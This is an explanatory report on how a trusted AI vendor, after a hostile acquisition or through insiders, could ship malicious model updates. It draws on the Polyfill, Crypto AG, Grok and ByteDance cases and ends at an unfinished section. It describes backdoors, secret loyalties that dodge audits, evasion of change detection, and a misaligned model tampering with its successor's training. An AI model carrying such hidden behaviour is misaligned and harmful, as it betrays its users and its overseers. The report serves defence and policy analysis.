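# Malicious updates from a trusted AI model vendor after a hostile acquisition or an internal compromise

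## How a model reaches its users, and whom they trust

A malicious model update is a harmful change to an AI model that reaches customers through the release process of their vendor, the supplier that trains or maintains the model and provides it to them. Two kinds of attacker could send such an update. A hostile acquirer gains ownership or control of the vendor and intends to use it against the vendor's customers. An insider either has legitimate access to the vendor's systems or is an intruder using the credentials of someone who does. In both cases, the customer receives the update from the source it expects. Few such incidents involving AI are on record, and much of what researchers know comes from laboratory experiments and attacks on other software.

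### From training to deployment

Staff at a hypothetical health ministry use a language model, software that produces text in reply to text, to summarise hospital incident reports, compare bids from medicine suppliers and write code for the patient-records system. The model's vendor then offers the ministry a new version.

The vendor first trained that version by feeding a neural network an enormous amount of text and adjusting the network's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicted the text well. The weights determine how the model responds. In post-training, the vendor adjusted them again, using smaller sets of chosen examples and human ratings, to make the model follow instructions and decline some requests. Release is the vendor's decision to make a version available to customers, and deployment is installing it on the machines that answer their requests. At deployment, the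 vendor or the customer usually adds a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each user's words, and filters that screen requests and replies.

Many people handle a model before it reaches its users. Different teams typically do the training, fine-tuning and deployment, and the model is kept in separate storage between these stages, according to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a security guide for organisations that build or buy AI.

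A model update is any vendor change that alters a deployed model's behaviour, even if the weights stay the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an innocent example. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to the software around its Claude models in Claude Code, its programming tool. One lowered the default amount of reasoning, one introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and one added a line to the system prompt requiring shorter answers. Users complained that Claude had got worse. Human and automated code review and several kinds of test had missed the bug. Weeks of internal testing had shown no decline from the added line, and Anthropic found a 3% drop on one measure only when it ran a broader set of evaluations while investigating the complaints.

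### Three ways to run the model

How much the ministry can do about an update depends on where the model runs. If the vendor hosts it and the ministry sends requests over the internet, the vendor can change anything at any time. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* commits the company to keeping the weights and configuration under a given model name unchanged and to issuing new versions under new names. The request router, the safety filters and the logic that picks each next word can still change under the old name. A hostile acquirer would inherit this commitment but would also be able to break it. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) contrasts hosted models with ordinary software components, which have version numbers and which developers test before choosing to adopt.

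The ministry would probably not notice a silent change through normal use of the model. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) recount in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that in 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone identified the bugs, even though they affected 16% of requests to one model at the peak.

Specialists are better able to detect changes to a hosted model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent hosted models the letter "x" every hour and recorded the probabilities that each model gave to the possible openings of its reply. These probabilities vary even when the model has not changed, so the method compares averages over many requests and flags shifts too large to be explained by that variation. In laboratory tests on five small open models, it detected changes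 as small as one step of further training. Changes made with LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning that alters the weights much less, were hard to detect with this method and with competing ones.

The same researchers then watched 189 endpoints, the addresses where companies serve models, for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They had no independent record to check these against. When they asked about earlier shifts, two companies did not answer and two declined to give details.

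Change detection can reveal that a model has changed, but not whether the change is a repair, a cost saving or an attack. A dishonest provider might also recognise the test queries and treat them differently from ordinary ones. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) includes this evasion among its attack scenarios. Nor will change detection expose an attacker who puts the harmful change inside an announced new version, since the ministry already expects the model to behave differently.

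Customers can usually postpone an update to a hosted model, but not refuse it for good. Microsoft, which serves OpenAI's models to US government customers through its Azure cloud, offers three policies for standard deployments: upgrade when a new default version appears, upgrade when the current version expires, or never upgrade automatically. Customers get at least two weeks' notice of a new default. Those who opt out of automatic upgrades keep their old version until Microsoft retires it, and then their deployment stops working.

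If the ministry downloads the weights and runs them on its own servers, the vendor can no longer reach that copy. Only the ministry's staff, its contractors or someone who breaks into its network can change it. Staff can detect an altered file by computing its hash, a short value that in practice changes if any part of the file changes. The ministry can also decline every later version for as long as its machines keep running, though it would then miss improvements and repairs. But a model with public weights gives this protection only to customers who hold the file themselves. Of the 37 suspected changes that Chauvin and colleagues found, 34 affected open-weight models that other companies were serving.

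A customer in this position has time to test a new version before adopting it, and a customer of a hosted model has some time to do so. Chishti and colleagues propose that customers write down their requirements, group their tests by type of risk and block any version that falls short. For a coding assistant, the thresholds might be a pass rate above 95% on database code, valid structured output every time and no security violations. Their trial was small, with 25 prompts run by hand on seven Claude models, but it exposed formatting failures that an overall score would have hidden. These tests are designed to catch accidental faults. If an attacker makes the harm depend on a rare condition, the model can pass every test because it behaves normally when that condition is absent.

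The most closed arrangement is a copy of the model sealed inside the customer's network. Sambi (2026), a vice-president at Google, announced that customers could run the company's Gemini models in their own data centres, including a fully disconnected version. Google's *Update and patch device* describes how to update a sealed appliance from the same product line. A technician downloads the package on a connected laptop and checks its digital signature, a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a particular key approved the file. The technician then carries the package in on a USB drive, checks the signature again and types one command to start upgrading the services, operating systems, network switch and storage. The key for checking the signature comes from Google's own instructions.

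When a ministry runs the model on an air-gapped machine, the vendor can neither push a change nor see the model at work. Anthropic has told a US court much the same about the copies of Claude that the Pentagon runs, according to *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (Axios, 2026). The ministry can refuse an update by not carrying it in. It is also the only party able to notice anything wrong, because outside researchers cannot send test queries to a machine with no connection. The ministry controls when an update enters and who brings it, but the vendor still makes the update, so a ministry that installs a malicious version runs the same one as everybody else.

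### Integrity

Information security usually has three aims: confidentiality, integrity and availability. For the ministry, a thief copying patient records or the vendor's weights would breach confidentiality, and an outage would be a loss of availability. Integrity is freedom from secret or unauthorised modification. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue that integrity gets the least attention of the three. They reason that outages cost vendors money directly, which gives vendors a market incentive to protect availability, and that the research organisation RAND has published a framework for preventing the theft of weights, while integrity has no equivalent. This is their judgement of the field, made as part of a case for government action, and not a measurement of spending or effort.

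The words "secret or" in the definition are important because a malicious update can be made without any unauthorised person touching a file. A new owner is legally entitled to order changes to the model, and a chief executive may be entitled to approve them. The update still violates integrity, because the vendor conceals from its customers what it changed. Checking only whether the proper person approved the update would not reveal this violation.

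Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on integrity into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage degrades the model, so the ministry's summaries leave out more and its code fails more often. Subversion makes the model serve the attacker. The model might compare medicine bids fairly for months and then favour one firm, or write slightly weaker code whenever it works on the patient-records system. Subversion can take the form of a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular condition, or a secret loyalty, which is an undisclosed disposition to advance the interests of a particular person, company or state. In an experiment reported in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers gave a model a secret loyalty by fine-tuning it to encourage violence by users whose extreme views would benefit a chosen politician, and to behave as an ordinary assistant with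 everyone else.

Banerjee and Aarne consider sabotage relatively easy to catch, because performance tests measure what it damages. The Claude Code episode is a reason for some caution, since a real decline got past the tests even though nobody was trying to hide the changes. Subversion is still worse for the defender, because a subverted model can score as well as an uncompromised one on every test of ability.

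### Attacks that do not need the vendor

Outsiders can try to corrupt a model by planting text on public websites and waiting for a vendor to collect it as training data. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that ended up in the training data of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, and let users get around its safety rules. Banerjee and Aarne call this method "spray and pray" because the outsider cannot control whether the text survives filtering or has the intended effect. Most post-training data is private, but an insider can read the filters, write examples that get past them, and add those examples directly to that data.

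Impostors, unlike compromised vendors, upload a malicious file to a public repository and hope that someone mistakes it for the real model. This is especially dangerous with some older file formats because just opening the file can run code on the victim's computer, as the Coalition for Secure AI warns. The customer's best protection is to confirm where the file came from, but this doesn't work against a compromised vendor because the file really did come from the vendor.

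A model might also develop harmful aims that nobody intended, which researchers call misalignment. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* distinguishes this from secret loyalty, in which a model serves the interests of a specific actor, called the principal. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests listing the possible principals and testing a model for loyalty to each, which defenders cannot do for accidental aims. It estimates that there are about 25 high-priority principals, or between 500 and 2,000 if the list includes every insider with access to training. These figures are one author's guess, however, and a hostile acquirer could be acting for a backer who is not on the list. Banerjee and Aarne also worry that a misaligned model doing research inside a vendor could tamper with the training of its successor,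 which may make the two threats harder to separate in future.

### The attack as a chain

An attack through the legitimate vendor has to go through five steps.

1. **Gain authority.** The attacker buys the vendor, or becomes, pressures or impersonates one of its trusted staff.
2. **Alter the model.** This could mean adding poisoned examples to post-training, or training a corrupt model elsewhere and swapping its weights for the genuine ones. An insider could also edit a checkpoint, a saved copy from partway through training, and force the run to restart from it. Rewriting the system prompt takes far less skill.
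3. **Pass the checks.** The harmful behaviour stays hidden during testing, or someone falsifies the results. The Coalition for Secure AI counts evaluations that nobody else can reproduce as a threat for this reason.
4. **Reach customers.** A hosted model changes for the ministry as soon as the vendor switches versions. For a downloaded or sealed model, the attacker has to wait until the ministry installs the update.
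5. **Act.** The favoured firm submits its bid, or the weakened code goes into service.

Separate pieces of evidence support these steps, but the chain as a whole is an argument about what a capable attacker could do. Chauvin and colleagues report that a modified system prompt for xAI's chatbot, Grok, reached users of the social network X on three occasions in 2025, and that xAI blamed two of these incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update. The secret-loyalty experiment shows that researchers can plant a selective harmful behaviour in a model's weights.

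Timing also affects the second step. According to the LessWrong essay, an implanted loyalty is most likely to survive if it is added at the very end of training, when no later training can wear it away, but vendors keep adjusting models after release. Those adjustments are an obstacle for an insider with a few days of access, but an owner who controls every later update could put the behaviour back.

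The attacker needs all five steps, so a defender in principle has to stop only one. But the first three take place inside the vendor, where a single owner or senior executive may have authority over everyone who trains the model, tests it or approves its release. The ministry has no say until the fourth step, and may have none even then if the vendor hosts the model. The defender therefore needs to find a step that someone outside the attacker's control can stop.

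## A new owner who inherits the vendor's trust

An attacker who buys the vendor gains the legal authority to change its model. After the sale, customers' systems continue to accept whatever the company sends. The two precedents with the fullest public record come from outside AI: a web service that was sold in 2024, and a Swiss maker of encryption machines that two intelligence services bought in 1970.

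### What passes with the purchase

A buyer can take over a vendor's business in two ways. In a merger or share purchase, the company continues under new shareholders and keeps everything it had. In August 2026, for example, Anysphere, which makes the AI programming tool Cursor, became a wholly owned subsidiary of the rocket company SpaceX (Nordqvist, 2026, *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*). In an asset purchase, the seller hands over particular items, such as a web address, and may keep the rest.

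| What the vendor holds | What a hostile owner could do with it |
|---|---|
| Signing keys | Approve a malicious file so that customers' signature checks accept it |
| Domains, the names in web addresses | Serve the file from the address that customers' software already contacts |
| Accounts with cloud companies and code repositories | Replace stored files or switch the hosted model |
| Staff | Use the people who know how to train and release the model |
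| Contracts | Keep whatever access to customers' data and networks the vendor already had |
| Automatic updates | Reach customers without waiting for them to decide anything |

Suppose the health ministry's vendor gets a new owner overnight. In the morning, the ministry's software connects to the usual address and finds a valid certificate. A new model file has a valid signature because the vendor still uses the same key. The vendor's login monitor records the usual engineers at their usual machines. These checks are meant to catch someone impersonating the vendor, so they don't detect a new owner who controls the real one. The ministry would have to learn of the sale from the news, a company register or a letter from the vendor.

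Staff are the least certain part of the purchase, since engineers can resign or reveal what they know. Buyers pay heavily to keep them. In its planned purchase of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, the chipmaker Nvidia has set aside up to $1 billion for employee retention, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). A hostile owner, however, might need only a few people who knew the plan, and could bring them in from outside.

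### Polyfill

A polyfill is a small piece of code that gives an old web browser a function it lacks. Websites that used the Polyfill service included a line of code that made each visitor's browser fetch polyfills from the service's domain. Website owners never handled the polyfills, just as customers of a hosted model never handle the weights.

*More than 100K sites impacted by Polyfill supply chain attack* reports that a Chinese company called Funnull acquired Polyfill's domain and its account on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, on 24 February 2024. Andrew Betts, who had created the service, publicly urged users to remove it from their sites. He wrote that he had never owned the domain and had no influence over its sale, so users who trusted Polyfill because of him had been relying on someone else even before the sale.

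Engineers at Cloudflare, which delivers web content for other companies, also warned that every website using the code would be compromised if a third party altered it, ITPro reports. Cloudflare and its competitor Fastly set up their own copies of the service to reduce that risk, according to Vumetric's *JavaScript supply chain attack impacts over 100K sites* (2024).

By June, the service was redirecting some visitors to scam and betting sites. The redirect worked only on mobile devices and was designed to evade researchers, according to cside's *The Polyfill[.]io web supply chain attack*, an account by a security company that helped to confirm the attack. The service also generated new code for each request, using the details that a browser sends about itself, so someone checking a website from an office computer could have received clean code every time. Because the code could vary, a Western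 Australian government advisory, WA SOC's *JavaScript Polyfill Supply Chain Attack* (2024), considered several kinds of attack likely. It also found that the redirect used a misspelt imitation of Google Analytics, a common tool for counting visitors.

Website owners complained about strange behaviour before any security company published a finding, according to SecurityWeek. The security companies Sansec and cside confirmed the attack on 25 June, four months after the sale.

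Estimates of the attack's size differ. Most early reports said 100,000 websites, but cside traces that number to a search engine that stopped counting at 100,000 by default, and puts the true figure above 490,000. The UAE Cyber Security Council counted more than 380,000 as potentially affected. These figures all count websites that used the service, not visitors the attackers redirected.

The response was quick once the attack was public. Google blocked advertisements for affected sites. By 27 June, the registrar Namecheap had taken action against Funnull's domain, and Italy's digital agency, AgID (2024), was urging public bodies to remove the service from their sites. The United States imposed sanctions on Funnull and its administrator in May 2025. But the UAE Cyber Security Council found that millions of sites still referred to the domain after its suspension.

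Polyfill is good evidence that a buyer can use inherited trust to attack users within months, and that a public warning at the time of sale may not persuade them to leave. It is weaker evidence about how an attack through an AI model would end. Researchers who captured the malicious code could read it to find out what it did, but nobody can yet read a model's weights in that way. Cloudflare and Fastly could offer a clean replacement because the project was open source. If the ministry's vendor hosts a closed model, no other company has a copy to offer. The Polyfill attackers also chose a crime that victims could see on their own phones. The ministry's staff would be much less likely to notice a model that slightly favours one medicine supplier.

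A leading AI vendor is harder for an attacker to buy than a web domain. The purchase would cost billions of dollars and make headlines, while a domain can change hands with little notice. Small vendors, and the suppliers of large ones, would cost less and attract less attention, so they are closer to Polyfill's position.

### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines that governments used to keep diplomatic and military messages secret. In 1970, the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company. They rigged the machines so they could easily break the codes, according to SecurityWeek, citing a classified CIA history that journalists obtained in 2020. Before and after the purchase, the company's customers included some 120 countries, including Iran, India and Pakistan. The two agencies owned the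 company jointly until about 1993, and the CIA then owned it alone until about 2018, according to The Black Vault, an archive of government documents.

These customers were governments with secrets to keep, and they had the machines in their own buildings. That did not protect them, because the maker had put the weakness in before delivery. Running a sealed copy of a model on its own servers would not protect a ministry either if the vendor had put a weakness in beforehand.

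People also suspected Crypto AG well before there was proof. Schneier on Security's *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* (2020) notes that people had long known the company was weakening its machines for the Americans, and that the classified documents giving the details were new.

The vendor's home government did not protect the customers either. Switzerland's parliamentary intelligence oversight committee (GPDel, 2020) found that the country's foreign intelligence service had known about the ownership since 1993. The service used this knowledge to decrypt foreign communications and did not inform the responsible minister. The committee also criticised the present service for playing down the case in 2019 when it should have clarified the legal position. Swissinfo reports that people in the defence ministry destroyed files between 2011 and 2014.

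A buyer can inherit a vendor's bad reputation as well as its customers' trust. Crypto International, the Swedish-owned successor to Crypto AG, then lost its Swiss export licence, a decision the committee criticised.

The case shows that a hidden owner can keep a weakened product on sale to governments for decades. How far this applies to AI depends on what the owner wants. The CIA and the BND wanted to read messages, which they could do by intercepting them, without visibly changing how the machines behaved. An owner who wanted a model to leak information through weak code might be equally hard to notice. But a model that steers purchasing decisions has to produce biased comparisons, which the ministry can keep and have examined later.

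The owner of a hosted AI model can also introduce a harmful change one day and withdraw it the next, which Crypto AG's owners could not do with a machine already in a customer's building. But training a large model usually involves several teams, any of which might notice something wrong and tell others. It is unclear from the Crypto AG record which of these differences matters more.

### Recent changes of ownership in AI

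Control of AI companies has changed hands several times since 2025. These deals are evidence that the first step of the attack is an ordinary commercial event, but not that any of the buyers is hostile.

On 2 February 2026, Elon Musk announced that SpaceX was acquiring xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot. Musk already owned both companies (Tamsut, 2026, *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI*), so Grok gained a new parent company but remained under the same person's control. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion (Profit, 2026, *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal*). xAI had bought the social network X in March 2025 for $33 billion in shares (Fortune, 2026).

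Cursor is a clearer case of control passing to someone new. According to Cursor, the acquisition began in April 2026 with a partnership to train models that included an option to buy the company for $60 billion. The purchase closed on 14 August. On 30 November, SpaceX announced that it was retiring the Cursor name and that the existing desktop application would become Grok Build (Faisal, 2026, *Cursor Is Now Grok Build*). SpaceX had rewritten the program from scratch in a few weeks, largely with its own AI agents. Smith (2026) argues in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* that checking such work is becoming the main bottleneck in software development.

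SpaceX announced these changes openly and says that the editor and its support for other companies' models work as before. Still, the episode gives a sense of how quickly a new owner can act, since SpaceX had replaced the entire program that developers were using within four months of the sale.

Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, but the deal has not closed. Nvidia's chief executive announced the $12.93 billion agreement on 3 September in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). More than 18 million people use the site to share over 3 million models, and more than 200,000 companies use it to find, adapt and run AI. Huang promised that the site would remain open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia's chips. On 4 December, EconoTimes reported that the companies still expected to close the deal in the first half of 2027 if regulators allowed it.

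Hugging Face did not make most of the models it hosts. Its owner would control the address customers download them from, but would not automatically hold the signing keys of the companies that made them. A customer could detect a substituted file by checking it against a hash obtained directly from the model's maker, but not against a hash that also came from Hugging Face.

None of these accounts of the SpaceX and Nvidia deals reports a malicious model update after a sale. The evidence that a new owner might send one comes from the Polyfill and Crypto AG cases, and from reasoning about what an owner is able to do.

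### Who counts as a hostile acquirer

A hostile acquirer needs both control of the vendor and a hostile purpose, and real arrangements can leave either in doubt.

A hidden owner easily fits the definition. The CIA and the BND secretly controlled Crypto AG and used it against the governments that bought its machines. In practice, a customer cannot assess the intentions of an owner it doesn't know exists. Asking a vendor to name its shareholders helps only if the named people are the real owners.

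A minority investor counts as an acquirer here if a side agreement gives it power over releases or over the people who run them, whatever the size of its stake. A board seat lets an investor see plans, vote on budgets and perhaps help choose the chief executive, but it does not normally let one director order engineers to alter a model. An investor who only uses the seat to get an accomplice hired is relying on an insider.

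Some companies take the influence of minority investors seriously. Before agreeing to the sale, Hugging Face turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia at a $7 billion valuation because it wanted to remain neutral, according to Parsers.vc's *Hugging Face Prioritizes Openness, Rejects Nvidia's $500M Bid*. The stake would have been roughly 7%. The source is minor, and the concern it describes was about commercial neutrality, not sabotage.

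A sound buyer may also come under pressure later. Suppose an honest company buys the ministry's vendor, and three years later its executives add a backdoor because a government threatens to jail them. It makes more sense to treat the government, rather than the buyer, as the hostile acquirer, since it gained control of the vendor when the executives gave in. No shares changed hands at that point, and a check on the buyer at the time of purchase would have found nothing wrong.

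The sale of a small supplier is perhaps the easiest case to overlook. According to an analysis of the Cursor deal summarised by daily.dev, Cursor built its Composer model by further training Kimi 2.5, a model from a Chinese company. A hostile buyer of a supplier like that could put a hidden behaviour into the next version of its model and hope that it survived the customer's further training. The vendor that the ministry deals with would still be honest and have the same owner. Polyfill was a case of this kind. It redirected the phones of people visiting websites that used it, most of whom had probably never heard of it.

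### Government review of purchases

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, reviews purchases that would give a foreign party control of an American business. It can also review some smaller stakes in companies with critical technology or sensitive personal data, if the investor would get a board seat or access to technical information. CFIUS can impose conditions, such as requiring the company to have a security committee of approved directors, and the president can block a deal or order the buyer to sell.

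The National Security and Investment Act 2021 gives the British government similar powers, which also cover British buyers. Anyone acquiring more than 25% of a company that does certain kinds of work in sensitive fields, including AI, must notify the government first. A deal that goes ahead without the required approval is void. The government can also review other deals, including asset purchases, but nobody has to notify it of an asset purchase. A sale like Polyfill's, of a domain and a code account, could therefore go through without any official looking at it.

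Both systems can stop a known foreign adversary from openly buying an important vendor, but they do less about harder cases. CFIUS has no role when one American company buys another, as SpaceX did with Cursor, unless a foreign party is behind the buyer, and a front company might conceal that party. Both governments judge a deal mainly by what they know when they review it, although they can impose conditions that last longer. Both are also protecting their own national security, and a foreign ministry that buys from an American vendor has no say in the decision. If the hidden owner were an American intelligence agency, CFIUS would be unlikely to help the ministry, just as the Swiss authorities would have been unlikely to help Crypto AG's customers.

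Competition authorities also review large purchases, but their purpose is to protect competition. The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI and a way to hurt rivals, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. A hostile buyer with no other AI business might raise no competition concerns.

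Deals can also take forms that avoid merger review. Nvidia licensed the chip company Groq's technology and hired its top executives in a $20 billion deal, without buying the company. Stan relays reports that the Justice Department was examining whether Nvidia had chosen this structure to avoid a review. Such a deal would not by itself give the buyer the vendor's signing keys or update channel, but it could leave customers depending on a company that had lost the people who understood its product.

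### Change-of-control clauses

A change-of-control clause lets one party to a contract cancel it, or demand new terms, when the other party gets a new owner. Cursor offered OpenAI's models to developers under a contract with such a clause. According to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, the clause gave OpenAI a limited period in which to cancel. OpenAI gave notice on 28 August 2026, two weeks after SpaceX's purchase of Cursor closed, and proposed to stop supplying its models on 12 November. It said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before, but it did not accuse SpaceX of tampering with Cursor. OpenAI's assessment was not neutral, since OpenAI and Musk were competitors and had spent the year in court against each other.

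OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that on 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement, which kept OpenAI's models in the tool and strengthened the protections on the use of the models and their outputs. OpenAI's right to leave had given it bargaining power.

In this case a supplier was protecting itself from its customer's new owner. The ministry would need the same right against its vendor. When news of the Cursor option broke, analysts cited by daily.dev advised corporate technology chiefs to demand such clauses.

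A clause of this kind works only if the ministry learns of the sale, so it would not have helped against Crypto AG's owners. It also has to cover sales further up the chain, such as the purchase of the vendor's parent company or an important supplier. Cancelling takes time too. OpenAI's proposed cutoff came 90 days after SpaceX took control of Cursor, and a hostile owner could change a hosted model on its first day in control. The ministry would be better protected if the contract also required the vendor to keep the old version running unchanged while the ministry decided what to do. It would still depend on the new owner to keep that promise, unless it held the weights itself. A ministry that has built its patient-records system around one model may also have no alternative to switch to.

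### Share structures

A vendor can make itself difficult to buy by giving a small group special shares with enough votes to refuse any bid, even though ordinary shareholders own most of the company.

Anthropic has a related arrangement, in which a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect directors to the company's board. A hostile bidder who bought up the ordinary shares would not gain the right to choose those directors.

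This defence depends on the people who hold the votes. Anthropic's trustees might favour a sale, or a government might pressure them. They serve limited terms, so an attacker could also try to influence who replaces them. Concentrated votes make a takeover on the open market much harder, but they reduce the number of people an attacker would have to persuade or threaten. Concentrating the votes also does not protect against an employee who already has access to the model.

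## Staff who turn, are pressured or are impersonated

An engineer who prepares a vendor's training data, or an administrator who chooses which file its servers load, may be able to change the health ministry's model without buying the company or notifying any regulator. But most insiders have less authority than an owner, and their colleagues might notice what they are doing.

xAI and ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, have both publicly blamed staff for tampering with their AI systems. Neither case involved a hidden backdoor in a model's weights. The case for worrying about insiders who could plant one rests on expert judgement and on what their access would let them do.

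### Four kinds of insider

Some employees attack their employer willingly. Possible motives include personal grievances, ideology, and espionage or sabotage for a foreign state, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a proposal for what AI companies should disclose about models they use internally.

Others act under threat. An engineer whose family is threatened has the same access and clean record as a willing traitor. Hiring checks would have found nothing, because the threat came later. But a coerced engineer may be looking for a way out, and might confess if the company made it safe.

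A vendor's systems treat an intruder with an employee's stolen credentials as that employee. Attackers used stolen credentials to publish a malicious release of LiteLLM, a tool for connecting software to AI models. In a fictional scenario by Banerjee and Aarne, set in 2028, Chinese intelligence operatives trick a vendor's engineers into giving up their credentials and use them to study how the vendor filters its training data. The operatives then fill public websites with harmful text that will pass the filters. A vendor watching only for unauthorised changes to its files would miss this, because the intruders change nothing inside the company.

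An executive may never touch the model but can order someone else to skip a check. The table's comparison of the four is inferred from their positions, because too few cases are on record to compare them by results. A log is a computer's record of who did what and when.

| Insider | Access | Cover story | Power over logs | Likely obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited or aggrieved employee | Whatever the job requires | Ordinary work or an honest mistake | Little, unless the job includes running the logging system | Colleagues, code review, fear of prison |
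| Coerced employee | Whatever the job requires | Ordinary work or an honest mistake | Little, with the same exception | Reluctance, and the chance of a confession |
| Intruder with stolen credentials | Whatever the victim's account allows | The victim's name and normal duties | Depends on whose account it is | Login checks, unfamiliar systems, an alert victim |
| Executive | Almost anything, on request | An urgent business need | Can order staff to delete logs or stop keeping them | Staff who refuse or report the order, and the board |

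The intruder's best target is therefore an administrator rather than a famous researcher. The executive has the most formal authority but usually needs other people's help to use it, which gives those people a chance to object.

### The changes to Grok's system prompt

In February 2025, an xAI employee added a line to Grok's system prompt telling it to ignore sources saying Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Musk controlled xAI and was then working for Trump. Users found the line because xAI let them read the prompt, according to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025). xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said the employee had thought the change would help and had not asked anyone to confirm it. He also said that Musk was not involved and that xAI reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out.

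Babuschkin also said that code reviewers had missed the change, eWeek reports. He presented the episode as a sign that the system was working. Publishing the prompt did work, but the company's own review failed, and customers would have had only that review to rely on if the prompt had not been public.

The second change, in May, was much more conspicuous. Grok's account on X began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked it about baseball, video games or the renaming of a streaming service. When Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photograph from a dog show and asked whether it was true, Grok replied about attacks on white farmers. Golbeck told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Newsday (2025), that someone had apparently hard-coded the answer and mistakenly made it appear far more often than intended.

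If she was right, the public noticed the change because its author was clumsy. An instruction that affected only questions about South African farms would have produced on-topic answers, and few people would have had a reason to complain.

xAI fixed Grok the same day and published an explanation nearly two days after the change. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the statement. It says that someone made an unauthorised modification at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that this person had circumvented the company's review process for prompt changes. xAI did not name the person or explain how they got round the review. It is therefore impossible to tell from outside whether the employee found a technical gap, used an emergency exemption or had help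 from a colleague. That the change was unauthorised at all is the company's own account.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team on duty around the clock to deal with bad answers that automated systems missed.

Outsiders can most easily check the first promise, and xAI's record on it is mixed. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages. xAI quoted a line of the system prompt as part of the cause, but Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, could not find that line in xAI's published prompt history (*Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*). He concluded that xAI was updating the public copy by hand and should automate the updates. By November, xAI was still regularly publishing its prompts, while OpenAI,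 Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their leading models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). Anthropic published the prompts for its own website and apps.

The Grok changes are real examples of staff altering a deployed model through the vendor's own channel. They are about the easiest such changes to discover, because anyone who obtains the prompt can read the offending line, which they couldn't do with a change to the weights. The company can also remove the line in minutes.

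### The ByteDance intern

In October 2024, ByteDance confirmed that an intern had maliciously interfered with AI model training that summer. It said rumours of damage involving more than 8,000 processors and millions of dollars were exaggerated, according to TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024). It had dismissed the intern, Tian Keyu, in August. In November, it sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. ByteDance claimed he had tampered with a research project's code in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team shared its resources, TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports. It also said the interference had not affected its official projects or other business.

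A court later ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit his wages, according to Bloomberg, which saw the ruling and is cited in ifeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). An appeal was still pending in October 2026, according to Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026).

Tian admits part of the accusation. He said on a podcast that he had used GPT to write a program that stopped or froze another intern's training jobs, about five times over about ten days. Yang (2026) reports in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”* that Tian said he did this because the other intern was stopping other people's jobs and the team's managers would not intervene. He denies "poisoning" anything but accepts that he should pay the damages.

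Five former colleagues tell a much more serious story. On the day the podcast came out, they published a statement under their own names, which Huxiu's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026) summarises. They allege that the sabotage began in March 2024, lasted until the end of July and damaged two projects, an image generator called LlamaGen and a video generator called Goku. Training normally improves a model through many small steps that reduce its errors. The colleagues say that Tian:

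- added noise to the weights of a component that LlamaGen's training relied on
- altered the training code so that the steps increased the model's errors
- doubled the size of the steps while the logs continued to show the normal value
- changed how the program shuffled its data, so that nobody could repeat a failed run and find the cause
- made one machine occasionally stop coordinating with the others, which froze the whole job.

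Huxiu points out that these technical claims come from one side of the dispute. Tian had not publicly answered them by mid-October, and the court's award does not show that they are true.

The colleagues also say that Tian left a "backdoor" on a shared disk, by which they mean a way to send commands to the computers. Neither side describes a finished model with harmful behaviour hidden in its weights. If ByteDance is right that the interference did not reach its products, it did not reach customers either.

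The allegations are still useful for thinking about detection. Banerjee and Aarne expect vendors to catch noise in a model's weights fairly easily, because the model's errors rise sharply compared with earlier saved versions. Banerjee adds in a separate essay that developers may be moving too fast to make the comparison, and that a drop in performance may not reveal its cause. If the colleagues' account is accurate, their team had the second problem for months. They could see that training was going wrong but thought a fault was the cause.

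### Who is likely to try

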